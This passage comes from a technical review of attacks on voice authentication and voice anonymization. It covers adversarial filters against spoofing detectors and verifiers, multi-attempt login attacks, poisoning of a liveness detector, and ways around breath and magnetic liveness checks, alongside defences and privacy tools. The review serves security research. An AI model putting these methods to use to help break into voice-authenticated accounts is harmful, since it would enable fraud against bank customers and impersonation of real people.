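Cullen and colleagues also propose measuring the signal-to-noise ratio both where the attack originates and at the victim's microphone. A loudspeaker close to the microphone can be too quiet to notice across the room and still have a strong effect. Most papers on speaker verification report only one ratio, calculated from the digital file, which doesn't give the ratio at either location.

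Distance and angle remain mostly untested for speaker verifiers, because each study tends to use only one arrangement. Newer work on speech recognition has the same limitation. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that an attack raised a recognizer's word error rate from 7.45% to 78.23% after playback, but the study kept the volume fixed and left other rooms, distances and noise levels to future work.

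None of these experiments sent the recorded sound through a telephone codec, which is the biggest omission for banks. A traditional telephone line removes everything above about 3,400 Hz, including any part of the perturbation there, and the codec then discards more detail. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on digital QFA2SR files by lowering the sampling rate of audio before it reached an x-vector system. The share of attacks the system correctly rejected rose from 10.4% to 88.6%, but its accuracy on genuine speakers fell from 97.2% to 44.8%. A bank's verifier would handle telephone sound better because developers train it on telephone calls. An attacker could likewise add a codec to the simulated channels.

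Retry limits also get little attention. Papers usually report the share of recordings that pass, but an attacker needs only one success before the account locks. In digital tests on a fixed-phrase verifier from the Chinese company Jingdong, 66% of QFA2SR's recordings passed, and the success rate rose to 96% when the attacker could make up to four attempts.

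## Attacks on verifier and detector at once, and defences against adversarial audio

Retry limits matter even more when a service runs a spoofing detector beside its verifier, because a single recording x then has to satisfy both:

verifier score(e, x) ≥ verifier threshold

detector score(x) ≥ detector threshold

The usual approach is to start from a clone and alter it until the detector accepts it too. Let g_v and g_d be the gradients of the two scores. A small step of size a in the direction that helps most with the detector has these effects:

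rise in detector score ≈ a × (g_d · g_d)

rise in verifier score ≈ a × (g_d · g_v)

A small step chosen to fool the detector always improves the clone's score with the detector, but it can raise or lower the clone's score with the verifier. In a recording with tens of thousands of samples, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a small step may barely lower the verifier's score. Larger changes are riskier because they start to alter the frequencies and moments that carry the victim's voice, and the clone may then stop matching the voiceprint.

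### Malafide, a filter aimed at detectors

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, avoided computing a new perturbation for every recording. They used a single filter m, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and chose it to

maximize the sum of detector score(m ∗ clone) over many clones

where ∗ is the convolution used earlier for playback. The filter suits one cloning system rather than one sentence or one victim, since each system leaves its own traces. The attacker prepares it in advance and can then apply it to new speech in real time. One filter made against RawNet2 cut several narrow frequency regions, presumably the ones where that detector found signs of synthesis.

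The researchers tested three detectors, both alone and combined with a verifier, on digital files from the 2019 ASVspoof contest. All the filters in the table are the same length, and each was made with full knowledge of the detector it attacked. The system's EER is the SASV-EER, which pools impostors and spoofs.

| Detector | Detector's EER, no filter | Detector's EER, filtered | System's EER, no filter | System's EER, filtered |
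|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 9.73% | 1.23% | 11.21% |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 21.46% | 2.62% | 6.96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with a graph network | 1.01% | 6.81% | 1.46% | 1.57% |

In the last row, the filter made the wav2vec detector nearly seven times as error-prone but hardly affected the complete system. Panariello and colleagues think that fooling this more complex detector takes so much distortion that the clone no longer fools the verifier. Longer filters gave the attacker more control over the sound, but they added audible reverberation and eventually also stopped the clone from fooling the verifier.

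Filters made for one detector sometimes worked against another. Those made for AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to as much as 23.9%, slightly more than filters made for RawNet2 itself did, but they never raised the wav2vec detector's EER above 3.6%. Filters made to fool the wav2vec detector made clones easier for AASIST to detect, lowering its EER to 0.23% or less.

### Malacopula, a filter aimed at verifiers

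Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, took the opposite approach and moved the clone's voiceprint closer to the victim's. An ordinary filter can only change the strength and timing of frequencies that are already there. Malacopula also filters powers of the signal:

output = c₁ ∗ x + c₂ ∗ x² + c₃ ∗ x³ + …

The squared and higher terms create new frequencies, as in a distorting loudspeaker. The software adjusts the filters c₁, c₂ and so on to raise the cosine similarity between the output's voiceprint and the victim's. Each set of filters fits one victim and one cloning system.

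The team computed the filters on one verifier, CAM++, used ECAPA-TDNN to choose the best version, and tested them on a third, ERes2Net. Error rates rose on all three, most on CAM++. The filters helped the attacker more with some cloning systems than with others, and added little to at least one that was already effective.

However, filtering made the clones sound worse. A program that predicts listeners' ratings on a five-point scale gave most unfiltered clones about 3 or 4 and most filtered ones between 1 and 2. Filtering also made 11 of the 13 cloning attacks easier for AASIST to detect, and the other two only marginally harder. These were clean studio recordings, though. Todisco and colleagues point out that the distortion resembles background or channel noise, so it might stand out less on a real call.

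### The two filters in ASVspoof 5

Of the seven filtered attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, three used Malafide, three used Malacopula, and one used both. The Malafide filters were made to fool AASIST, and the Malacopula filters to fool CAM++. The entrants used other systems, so the contest tested how well the filters transferred.

In the closed condition, where pretrained models were forbidden, adding Malafide to a text-to-speech attack made the detectors perform substantially worse. Malacopula did less damage to detectors, and the best entry detected two attacks better with Malacopula than without it. Malacopula had more effect on the verification track, where Wang and colleagues report that it raised the median a-DCF of the better half of entries by more than 0.1.

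Pretrained front ends greatly narrowed the gap between filtered and ordinary clones in the open condition, although filtered clones were generally still harder to detect. The hardest attack to detect in that condition was A28, the downloaded copy of YourTTS, which had no adversarial filter. Choosing good cloning software helped the attacker more than adding a filter made for a different detector.

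This is weaker evidence about an attacker who targets a pretrained detector directly. When Panariello and colleagues did that, the best filter raised the wav2vec detector's EER from 1.01% to 12.30%.

### A complete login in six attempts

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner attacked a stricter setup. The service prompts for a random phrase, and the recording must pass a verifier, a detector and a speech recognizer that checks the words. The attacker gets three or six tries and learns only whether each one succeeded.

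Their method needs neither queries nor a substitute detector. They reasoned that detectors rely on a few general differences between synthetic and human speech, such as unnaturally empty pauses, missing echo, the balance of energy across frequencies and the characteristic noise of a cloning program. A fixed series of alterations makes the clone more like a real recording in these respects. A last step uses the attacker's own verifier to make the voice more like the victim's. The alterations take about four seconds.

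The researchers tried this on 474 clones from the 2019 ASVspoof data, chosen by ear for their quality. The most vulnerable of 14 openly available detectors accepted 65.8% of the clones as human, up from 1.9%, and another, based on wav2vec 2.0, accepted 11.6%, also up from 1.9%. Acceptance by a verifier of the same type as the attacker's own rose from 66% to 94%, but it fell from 86% to 75% on Resemblyzer, an open-source neural verifier, and from 69% to 65% on Amazon's Voice ID.

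The table gives estimated success rates within six attempts against some of the combinations.

| Detector | x-vector verifier, plain clones | x-vector verifier, altered clones | Voice ID, plain clones | Voice ID, altered clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 10.8% | 99.3% | 3.8% | 92.0% |
| AASIST | 13.1% | 76.4% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| LCNN | 17.5% | 63.4% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| RawGAT-ST | 17.5% | 48.0% | 1.3% | 17.5% |
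| wav2vec 2.0 | 10.8% | 42.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% |

The headline figure of 99% is for the weakest pairs. The paper names RawDarts with Voice ID as the strongest pair, at 15.55%, but its results show a lower figure, 9.55%, for LCNN with Voice ID.

Kassis and Hengartner calculated the success rates for three and six attempts rather than testing them. They took the share of clones that passed both verifier and detector, multiplied it by 0.86 to account for the speech recognizer (an average from 25 recordings on each of two services), and assumed that attempts were independent. For the x-vector and wav2vec pair, this gives about 8.9% for one attempt and 42.8% for at least one success in six. If a particular victim's clones tend to pass or fail together, six attempts could succeed little more often than one, so the true six-attempt figure lies between those two numbers. The pairs with Voice ID are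 also hypothetical, because Amazon's service had no spoofing detector at the time. Amazon added one after the researchers reported their results.

The team also sent the clones through real telephone calls, feeding the audio in from a computer and recording it at the other end. Only eight of the detectors worked on telephone audio. The wav2vec detector accepted 6.0% of the altered clones, compared with 1.5% of the plain ones, and the other seven accepted between 22% and 57% of the altered clones. These results are for single attempts against detectors alone.

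Altered clones sounded less like the victim to human listeners. When 20 people compared recordings with the victim's real speech, they said the speakers were different for 30% of plain clones and 50% of altered ones.

### SMIA: searching the quiet parts of the spectrum

Kamel and Sood (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, also start from a clone but use the target's responses to guide the changes. Their software alters only the quiet parts of the spectrogram, where listeners are least likely to notice, either erasing them or filling them in from louder moments in the same frequency band. A search program varies how much of the quiet sound is altered, submits the result, and tries again.

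The table shows attack success rates against pairs of verifier and detector. The clones came from either the 2019 contest or Fish Speech, a newer cloning service.

| Verifier | Clones | RawNet2 | RawGAT-ST | RawPC-Darts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | 2019 contest | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| DeepSpeaker | 2019 contest | 59% | 71% | 30% |
| x-vector | Fish Speech | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| DeepSpeaker | Fish Speech | 93.5% | 93.5% | 66.5% |

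The attack did worst against DeepSpeaker paired with RawPC-Darts. Kamel and Sood explain that the changes needed to fool this detector were strong enough to damage the speaker's identity, so the verifier rejected the voice. The wav2vec row for Malafide shows the same conflict. The clone's quality also matters, since the newer clones did much better against the same pair. Small differences in the table mean little because the search is partly random. With Fish Speech clones, for example, RawPC-Darts and the x-vector verifier together apparently let more through than RawPC-Darts did alone (87.9%), which a stricter system shouldn't do.

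These rates are far higher than Kassis and Hengartner's, but SMIA is allowed up to 100 tries in each of three modes. A bank that locks the account after six failures would stop most of that search. Kamel and Sood say the attack also works when the service returns only "accepted" or "rejected". But then every failure scores zero and the search ends at the first success, so the search has no feedback to guide it and is in effect guessing. All three detectors are older designs without a pretrained front end, so the results don't show how well SMIA would work against the type that resisted Malafide best.

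None of these attacks on complete systems went through a real loudspeaker. Kamel and Sood describe their tests of playback and internet calls as simulations, and those covered verifiers only. Malafide might survive playback fairly well, because two filters have the same effect in either order:

h ∗ (m ∗ clone) = m ∗ (h ∗ clone)

The played clone therefore reaches the microphone with the filter still applied, at least if the loudspeaker doesn't distort. SMIA's changes are probably more fragile, because echo and noise in a room fill quiet moments. Playback would also add the traces that replay detectors look for in both cases.

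### Training on attacks and altering the input

Adversarial training puts perturbed recordings into the training data with their correct labels. In its standard form, developers choose the network that

minimizes the average over recordings x of the largest error(x + δ) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

so the network learns from the most damaging small perturbation they can find for each recording. This is slow, since every training step includes an attack. It also prepares the network mainly for changes of the kind and size used in training. Kassis and Hengartner cite evidence that adversarial training loses its effect against unfamiliar attacks, and most of their own alterations aren't small optimized perturbations at all. An attacker who knows about the training can also compute fresh gradients on the hardened network, or simply use a larger ε.

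Another option is to alter each incoming recording before the models receive it, by smoothing it, rounding its samples or removing high frequencies. A finely calculated perturbation may not survive, while the voice mostly does. But an attacker who knows the transformation T can include it in the calculation, just as others include a room, and

maximize score(e, T(x + δ))

If T is random, the attacker averages over many versions of it. Kassis and Hengartner cite Chen and colleagues' finding that smoothing and a related method, audio squeezing, didn't stop FakeBob.

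They also tested two defences against their own attack. The first removed pauses, since the attack relies partly on making pauses sound natural. A detector designed to work without silence then had an EER of 24.34% on ordinary test data, before any attack. The second removed everything above 4,000 Hz. With this defence, the detector kept a low EER of 2.11% and accepted only 0.63% of plain clones, but 11.18% of the altered ones. The attack had not been adjusted for either defence, so these results, if anything, overstate how well the defences work.

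The wav2vec detector accepted about half as many altered clones after a phone call as from direct digital files, which suggests that a telephone channel could help as a defence. Kassis and Hengartner propose simulating one even for logins through an app, and combining it with a detector trained on noisy speech. They haven't tested this defence against an attacker who prepares for the simulated channel.

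### Resynthesize and compare

Purification uses the fragility of perturbations to detect them. A vocoder, a neural codec or a pretrained speech model rebuilds the recording, and the verifier scores both versions:

change = |score(e, x) − score(e, rebuilt x)|

The service raises an alarm if rebuilding the audio changes the score by a large amount. The rebuilding model is trained only on genuine speech, so it reproduces a voice well but a perturbation badly. In an invented example, a customer's score might go from 0.70 to 0.67, while the score of an impostor using a perturbation might fall from 0.45 to 0.10. An ordinary clone would usually pass this check because its score comes from the voice itself, which the model reproduces well, so purification can't replace a spoofing detector.

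The AdvSV 2.0 team tested a version that rebuilds speech with a vocoder and scores it with a ResNet verifier. The test set held about 547,000 perturbed recordings, mostly played through real loudspeakers in the studio. The EER was 19.8%. With a threshold chosen beforehand on other data, the method missed 30.0% of the perturbed recordings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to perturbations made on other verifiers, which change the ResNet's score less. Some of those misses would be harmless to a bank that uses the same ResNet at login, since a perturbation that barely changes the score may not get the attacker in.

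An attacker who knows about purification has a clear target, which is to make both scores high:

maximize the smaller of score(e, x + δ) and score(e, rebuilt (x + δ))

If both pass, little change is left to detect. Vocoders are neural networks, so the gradient can pass back through them. The perturbation would probably have to be louder, as it does when an attacker allows for playback.

### Learning only from genuine speech

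Any detector trained on known perturbations may miss new ones. One-class detection avoids this by training on bona fide speech alone. A network turns each recording into a vector z, and training looks for a centre c and radius R that

minimize R² + average of max(0, |z − c|² − R²)

The first term keeps the sphere small, and the second penalizes genuine recordings that fall outside it. At login, the detector flags any recording whose distance from c exceeds R. It requires no information about which verifier the attacker targeted.

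But genuine speech varies a lot too. Wang and colleagues trained a basic version on Libri-Light audiobooks, and it flagged 65.7% of genuine speech from VoxCeleb2, which comes from YouTube. Their method, CODA-OCC, gives each layer of wav2vec 2.0 a separate sphere and keeps the centres apart, which preserves the different information in each layer. It also learns spheres for audiobooks and for VoxCeleb2 speech and pulls the two together.

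| Method | Audiobook speech wrongly flagged | VoxCeleb2 speech wrongly flagged | Perturbed recordings missed | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% | 19.8% |
| Basic one-class | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 37.4% |
| With a sphere for each layer | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% | 18.1% |
| With the two collections aligned | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| CODA-OCC (both changes) | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

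CODA-OCC misses far fewer attacks than purification but flags slightly more of the VoxCeleb2 speech. If 10,000 genuine callers sounded like VoxCeleb2, it would wrongly flag

10,000 × 0.199 = 1,990

of them, compared with 260 if they sounded like audiobooks. Suppose ten attackers with perturbed audio also call that day. The detector would catch about nine, so roughly one alarm in 225 would be real. A bank couldn't reject callers on that basis, though it could ask the flagged ones an extra security question if it were willing to question a fifth of its customers.

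The false alarm rate on a phone line may be higher than 19.9%, because CODA-OCC was trained on other VoxCeleb2 recordings and neither collection consists of telephone calls. The rate on VoxCeleb2 before the alignment step, 33.2%, may be a better guide to speech from an unfamiliar source.

### Attackers who know the defence

The perturbations in AdvSV 2.0 were computed to fool verifiers, and the software took no account of purification or CODA-OCC. The error rates in the table therefore apply to attackers who don't know that the defence exists. An attacker with a copy of a one-class detector could add its distance to the calculation and

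maximize score(e, x + δ) − λ × distance(x + δ)

where λ sets how much weight to give to staying inside the sphere. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test.

The Malafide experiments come closer to an adaptive test, because the attackers had full access to each detector. The wav2vec detector became much less accurate, and the complete system resisted the attack mainly because the verifier rejected the distorted clones. But Panariello and colleagues optimized their filter against the detector alone. An attacker who also optimized against the verifier's score might have found a filter that got the clones past both.

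## Hiding a speaker's identity with perturbation and anonymization

Someone who posts a video or sends a voice message may want a verifier to fail, because anyone with another recording of them could use one to find out who is talking. The roles are then reversed. The speaker alters the audio, and the attacker runs the verifier. If e is the speaker's own voiceprint and x′ is the altered recording, the speaker wants to

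minimize score(e, x′)

while people and speech recognizers still understand the words. One way is to add a perturbation to the speaker's own voice, so that friends still recognize it. Another is to resynthesize the speech in a different voice, which hides the speaker from human listeners too.

### Perturbing one's own voice

Computing a perturbation by following the gradient is too slow for live use. Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *V-Cloak*, instead trained a network to produce one in a single pass, which takes about 1% of the recording's length. Training minimizes

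score(e, x′) + α × lost intelligibility + β × audible noise + γ × size of the perturbation

with the usual limit ε on each sample. The intelligibility term measures how much a speech recognizer's output changes, and the noise term counts only the parts of the perturbation that the speech doesn't mask.

With ε = 0.1, the average EER of five verifiers rose from 6.8% to 46.1% on English audiobooks, while the speech recognizers' average word error rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.7%. Most similarity ratings from 102 volunteers were between 7 and 10 out of 10. But the perturbation was fairly loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.4 dB, compared with about 31 dB for FakeBob's digital attacks. Of the simple clean-up methods the team tried, MP3 compression was the most effective, lowering the EER to 36.8%.

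### What the attacker knows

An EER near 50%, no better than guessing, is good news here. But a weak attack also produces a high EER, so the figure means little without knowing what the attacker did. Researchers mainly consider three attackers:

- An ignorant attacker compares the altered recording with an ordinary one, using an ordinary verifier.
- A lazy-informed attacker first puts the comparison recording through the same anonymization software, so that both have similar distortions.
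- A semi-informed attacker also anonymizes a large collection of speech from known speakers and retrains the verifier on it.

Deng and colleagues use "semi-informed" differently, to mean an attacker who only tries to remove the noise. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) considers the retraining attacker the most realistic. Anyone who can get the software can carry out this attack without knowing which replacement voice it used for a particular recording.

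The table shows EERs from four sources. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues, 2019) tested early methods, and *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports the first contest in voice anonymization. The V-Cloak figures are for its basic version. The last three rows come from *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compared systems for live speech. The tests used different verifiers, so the figures are comparable within a row but not always between rows.

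| Method | Ignorant attacker | Lazy-informed attacker | Semi-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural voice conversion, 2019 | 49.9% | – | 10.5% |
| VoicePrivacy 2020, best results | above 50% | 33–43% | 16–26% |
| V-Cloak | 46.1% | 26.5% | – |
| TVTSyn | – | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | – | 47.2% | 15.9% |
| LiveAnon | – | 48.8% | 32.3% |

TVTSyn and LiveAnon appear to hide identity equally well until the attacker retrains the verifier on converted speech. LiveAnon, like the version of Stream-Voice-Anon in the table, converts everyone to the same voice, so an ordinary verifier detects little difference between any two speakers. A retrained verifier learns to use the cues that remain after conversion, such as timing and pronunciation habits.

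The 2019 result is especially discouraging because that conversion also garbled the words. A speech recognizer had a word error rate of 115%, meaning it made more errors than there were words, yet the retrained verifier still had an EER of only 10.5%.

V-Cloak also has a targeted version, which moves every recording towards one chosen voiceprint. This version did better against an attacker who anonymized the comparison recording, with an EER of 42.6% if the attacker didn't know the chosen voiceprint and 36.5% if they did. But Deng and colleagues left attackers who retrain their models to future work, so both figures may be far too optimistic.

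Giving each person a permanent replacement voice can make them easier to identify than their real voice does, if the attacker knows who has which voice. When Srivastava and colleagues tried this, an x-vector attacker without that knowledge had an EER of 43.0%, but one with it had an EER of 0.2%, compared with 4.3% for unaltered speech. The VoicePrivacy rules now forbid this, so software must choose a voice independently for each recording or use the same one for everybody.

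### The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge

Most entries in the VoicePrivacy contest are voice conversion systems that give each recording the voice of a "pseudo-speaker", often keeping the original pitch. The 2024 edition required them to preserve emotion as well as words, since a call centre, for example, might want to analyse customers' moods without identifying them.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 systems from 13 teams. The attacker was an ECAPA-TDNN retrained on each system's output. The emotion score is the share of recordings that a classifier labelled correctly, averaged over anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, so guessing would give 25%. The table includes B5, the baseline with the highest EER. B5's word and emotion scores come from *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues), which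 uses the same English recordings.

| System | Attacker's EER | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| B5 baseline | 34% | 4.4% | 38% |
| T9 | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T8-1 | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |

T8-1 transcribes the speech and has text-to-speech software read the transcript aloud. This keeps only the words, which explains both the almost perfect privacy and the loss of emotion. The classifier recognized almost none of the sad recordings as sad.

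T8-5 randomly applies either that method or voice conversion, which it uses for 40% of recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues say that conversion systems of this type typically have an EER of no more than 10%. Those recordings may therefore be much less protected than the average EER of 41.3% suggests, and a speaker can't tell beforehand which ones they will be. Averages can also obscure differences between people. Another entry, T17, had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men.

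T10-2 kept far more emotion than T8-5 at a similar EER, but its developers broke the rules on anonymizing the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attacker.

### Better attackers in 2025 and 2026

Contestants in 2024 trained the attacking verifier with a fixed recipe. The organisers then held a contest to attack three baselines and four of the strongest entries. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the 11 teams cut the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points. The most successful approach adapted a ResNet that was already good at recognizing speakers to anonymized speech, whereas the standard attacker had been trained only on anonymized speech.

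The 2025 paper concludes that the earlier contest overestimated privacy, but that the best systems still had EERs above 25%. The 2026 report gives the EERs as 20% or more in one place and below 20% in another.

The organisers strengthened the standard attacker for the 2026 contest. The new attacker combines WavLM with an ECAPA-TDNN and trains on about 9,000 hours of converted speech before adapting to the system under test. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the previous one. With the new attacker, the EER fell from 30.3% to 14.3% for baseline B4, from 34.3% to 21.3% for baseline B5, and from 32.3% to 18.0% for LiveAnon. Part of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now also pairs men with women.

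An EER of 18% still leaves the attacker with plenty of false matches. Suppose one of 1,000 people made an anonymized recording, and the attacker has a sample of each person's speech. At the equal-error threshold, the attacker would wrongly match

999 × 0.18 ≈ 180

people and would include the right one 82% of the time. That isn't an identification, but it removes about four fifths of the suspects, and other clues, such as what the person talks about, could narrow the list further.

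Much of a speaker's identity seems to lie in rhythm and melody, judging by two of the multilingual baselines for 2026. Both transcribe the speech and synthesize it again. BM2 keeps the original timing and a randomly altered version of the pitch and loudness, while BM3 predicts all of these from the text. The average EER over four languages was 11.8% for BM2 and 40.5% for BM3, though BM3 reached only 22.7% in English. However, BM3 scored 24.8% on preserving emotion, no better than guessing. Word error rates were also high, at 31.0% for BM2 and 22.0% for BM3.

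Software that anonymizes live speech can't wait for the end of the sentence. LiveAnon takes features from inside a speech recognizer, and a model generates audio that matches them, continuing a three-second sample of the replacement voice. The delay is half a second, or about a third of a second in a faster setting, which is noticeable in conversation. The anonymized speech has a word error rate of 4.3% and an emotion score of 44%, compared with 1.8% and 70% for the original speech. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether an attacker could link several anonymized recordings of the same person.

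### Protecting recordings against cloning and comparison

Perturbation can also protect a recording from voice cloning. AntiFake and similar tools add a perturbation before the speaker publishes the recording, so that zero-shot cloning software computes the wrong voiceprint. The recording still sounds like the speaker, but a clone made from it should sound like someone else.

Someone cloning a voice can first try to remove the perturbation, much as a verifier's owner can purify incoming audio. *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that existing purification methods removed some of the protective noise but also distorted the voice. Different speakers' voices became more alike, and the cleaned recordings moved further from the originals, which made the clones less accurate. The paper proposes a second stage that repairs the cleaned recording using its phonemes as a guide.

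Panariello and colleagues use the same idea to support anonymization. Their perturbation goes on a person's public recordings, which an attacker might use for comparison. B4 and B5 both represent speech as a sequence of codes from a fixed list. The perturbation pushes as many moments as possible over the boundary into a different code, by

maximizing the average of |features of x − features of (x + δ)| over all moments

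When the attacker runs the protected recording through the anonymizer, the output is mostly unintelligible and useless for comparison. With B4 and the 2026 attacker, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 14.3% to 44.5%. The perturbation, about 34 dB below the speech, raised the word error rate of the protected recordings from 1.85% to 7.0%, although a similar perturbation for B5 raised it only to 2.2%.

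An attacker who knew about the protection could almost completely undo it with DAP, a purification model trained on speech with adversarial perturbations. Two milder methods left the EER at 20–22%. Panariello and colleagues argue that the protection still makes the attack take more effort. But the speaker has to choose a perturbation before uploading, while the attacker can save the file and wait for better purification software. An attacker who found one old, unprotected recording could also use that instead.

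### Protecting live speech in a room

All these methods alter a digital file or stream, but a phone in the same room may record the speaker's real voice directly. Resynthesis can't help in that case. A loudspeaker could play a protective perturbation while the person speaks, as in the live attacks on verifiers. Zhang and colleagues had a laptop play a perturbation while volunteers spoke, and their results suggest that this can work.

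The defender's task is easier in one respect, since any wrong identity will do, but harder in most others. Zhang and colleagues had measured the room and had full access to the verifier, but someone hiding from an unknown phone doesn't know where it is and has no access to the attacker's model. The perturbation has to work wherever a microphone might be, for words that nobody has spoken yet. An attacker with two microphones might also separate the voice from the loudspeaker's sound, and one who knows the perturbation could retrain the model on speech that contains it.

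Deng and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest including room echoes in V-Cloak's training. A perturbation played in a room might confuse a known verifier at a known position, but there is no good evidence that it would protect a conversation from an unknown listener. Loud ordinary noise would be more dependable, but the people talking would have trouble hearing each other.

### When a privacy tool can impersonate

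V-Cloak's targeted version hides a speaker by moving a recording towards a chosen person's voiceprint, which is also the aim of impersonation attacks on verifiers. When Deng and colleagues converted recordings towards ten other speakers, 99.99% matched the intended person. The test used digital files and no spoofing detector, but the same tool could clearly help someone attack a voice login.

Deng and colleagues present V-Cloak partly as protection against identity theft, because it keeps usable voiceprints out of public recordings. Their ethics discussion mainly concerns people using it to evade lawful voice analysis, for instance in criminal cases. They promise to give details to bodies that may legally carry out such analysis, and to withhold the code for 90 days after notifying them. Neither measure would stop an impostor who got the code later. Tomashenko and colleagues describe another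 response to investigators' needs, recoverable anonymization, which lets authorized people restore the original voice but makes whoever holds the means of recovery a target too.

Resynthesis has the same conflict. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) proposes hiding speakers with existing multilingual text-to-speech models instead of building dedicated software. Whether such a model hides one person or imitates another depends largely on whose voice the user supplies. An artificial voice reduces the risk of impersonating someone, but many systems borrow a real person's voice. LiveAnon's tests gave every speaker the voice of one volunteer from a public speech collection. If that volunteer used voice login, everyone with the software would have a possible clone of the volunteer's voice.

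Most anonymized speech comes from voice conversion or text-to-speech, so it counts as spoofed under the ASVspoof 5 definition. A bank's spoofing detector can't distinguish callers who use such software for privacy from those who use it for fraud, so a customer who uses it for privacy would have to turn it off to log in by voice.

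## Checking that a live person is speaking

A liveness check measures something physical about how a sound was made, such as breath, a moving jaw or a loudspeaker's magnet. Spoofing detectors search the audio for traces of forgery. Better cloning software can remove those traces, but it doesn't change the loudspeaker that nearly every attack through the microphone needs.

### Breath at close range

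When a person says "p" or "t", a small jet of air leaves the mouth. If the jet hits a nearby microphone, it produces a thump at about 100 Hz and below, which engineers call pop noise. A loudspeaker's cone moves back and forth without blowing a jet, and a small loudspeaker can barely reproduce a recorded thump.

VoicePop, a 2019 system for smartphones, detects these thumps and measures how strong they are and how suddenly they start and stop. *SyntheticPop* (Jamdar and Belman, 2025) reports that VoicePop distinguished live speech from replays with 93.5% accuracy in a test with only 18 participants. The user has to speak close to the phone because the jet fades quickly. An attacker might reproduce the thumps by playing a close-up recording through a loudspeaker with strong bass, or by blowing on the microphone at the right moments.

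Jamdar and Belman attacked VoicePop by poisoning, or tampering with the examples a detector learns from. They added a low tone to a fifth of the training samples and labelled these fakes as genuine. The retrained detector accepted 95.9% of fakes. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (Jamdar and Belman, 2026) describes a newer version that adds short artificial pops only where a plosive occurs, which makes the tampering harder to see in the waveform. The detector retrained this way accepted 81.7% of fakes, compared with 84.3% when the poisoned speech contained no added pops.

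These results are weak evidence about pop noise itself. The researchers had to rebuild VoicePop, and their sample counts match the 2019 ASVspoof set of synthetic speech, which contains no replays. With the full training set, their unpoisoned copy was 69% accurate, while labelling every recording as fake would have been 90% accurate. The detector trained on the smaller set used for the poisoning tests was only 37.5% accurate and accepted 61% of fakes before any poisoning.

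### Movement in the mouth

Speech sounds come from slightly different places, such as the lips for "p" and the back of the tongue for "k". VoiceLive, from 2016, uses a phone's two microphones to measure how the difference in arrival time changes from one sound to the next. A single loudspeaker cone doesn't reproduce these changes. The distances involved are so small that a slight movement of the phone can hide the effect, so the user has to hold the phone still in front of the mouth. A higher sampling rate helps measure them more finely, since sound travels about 7 mm between samples at 48,000 samples a second but only 1.8 mm at 192,000.

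VoiceGesture measures movement directly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices*, describe a version in which the phone emits a 20,000 Hz tone and records its reflections from the lips, jaw and tongue. A surface moving at speed v, at an angle α to the direction of the phone, shifts the tone by

frequency shift ≈ 2 × 20,000 × v × cos(α) / c

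where c is the speed of sound. A jaw moving straight towards the phone at 10 cm per second gives a shift of about 12 Hz. A loudspeaker cone moves along only one line, so its reflections form a much simpler pattern.

The software compares the pattern with the one the customer recorded at enrolment, so it also checks whose mouth is moving. Any one sound distinguishes speakers by only a small margin, but a whole passphrase provides many sounds to compare. With a sound lasting a quarter of a second, the software can detect differences of about 4 Hz, which corresponds to 3.4 cm per second. In an earlier study, the average lip and jaw speeds of five people differed by 4 and 6 cm per second.

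Zhang and colleagues consider an attack in which a distant loudspeaker plays the victim's passphrase while someone mouths it in front of the phone. In tests with 21 participants, the equal error rate (EER) was 1.26% against recordings played through loudspeakers and 1.21% against mimicry by four students, who had studied videos of the victims' mouths and practised copying them. Four attackers are too few to show how well a determined mimic would do. People whose mouths moved less were easier to impersonate.

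With one microphone, accuracy fell from 90% at 20 cm to 42% at one metre. Combining the signals of seven microphones kept it above 98% throughout that range, although only one person took part in the test.

### The loudspeaker's magnet

Most loudspeakers contain a permanent magnet and a coil. Current in the coil creates a changing magnetic field, which pushes the cone, and a phone's compass sensor can pick up the change. *MagLive* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal error rate of 0.77% with this cue. Earlier magnetic checks used thresholds for the field's strength and rate of change, and the user had to move the phone along a set path. MagLive needs no special movement. It filters out slow changes, uses the voice recording to find the matching stretch of magnetic data, and passes that to a neural network.

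A small magnet's field falls with the cube of distance, so MagLive first checks that the sound source is close. If one microphone receives four times as much sound energy as the other, the source is twice as far from the other microphone. If the arrival times also show that the two distances differ by 10 cm, they must be 10 and 20 cm.

An attacker could choose a loudspeaker that doesn't need a voice coil, such as a piezoelectric model, which bends a ceramic disc, or an electrostatic one, which uses charged plates. These should leave a much weaker magnetic trace, if any.

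### The spread of power across frequencies

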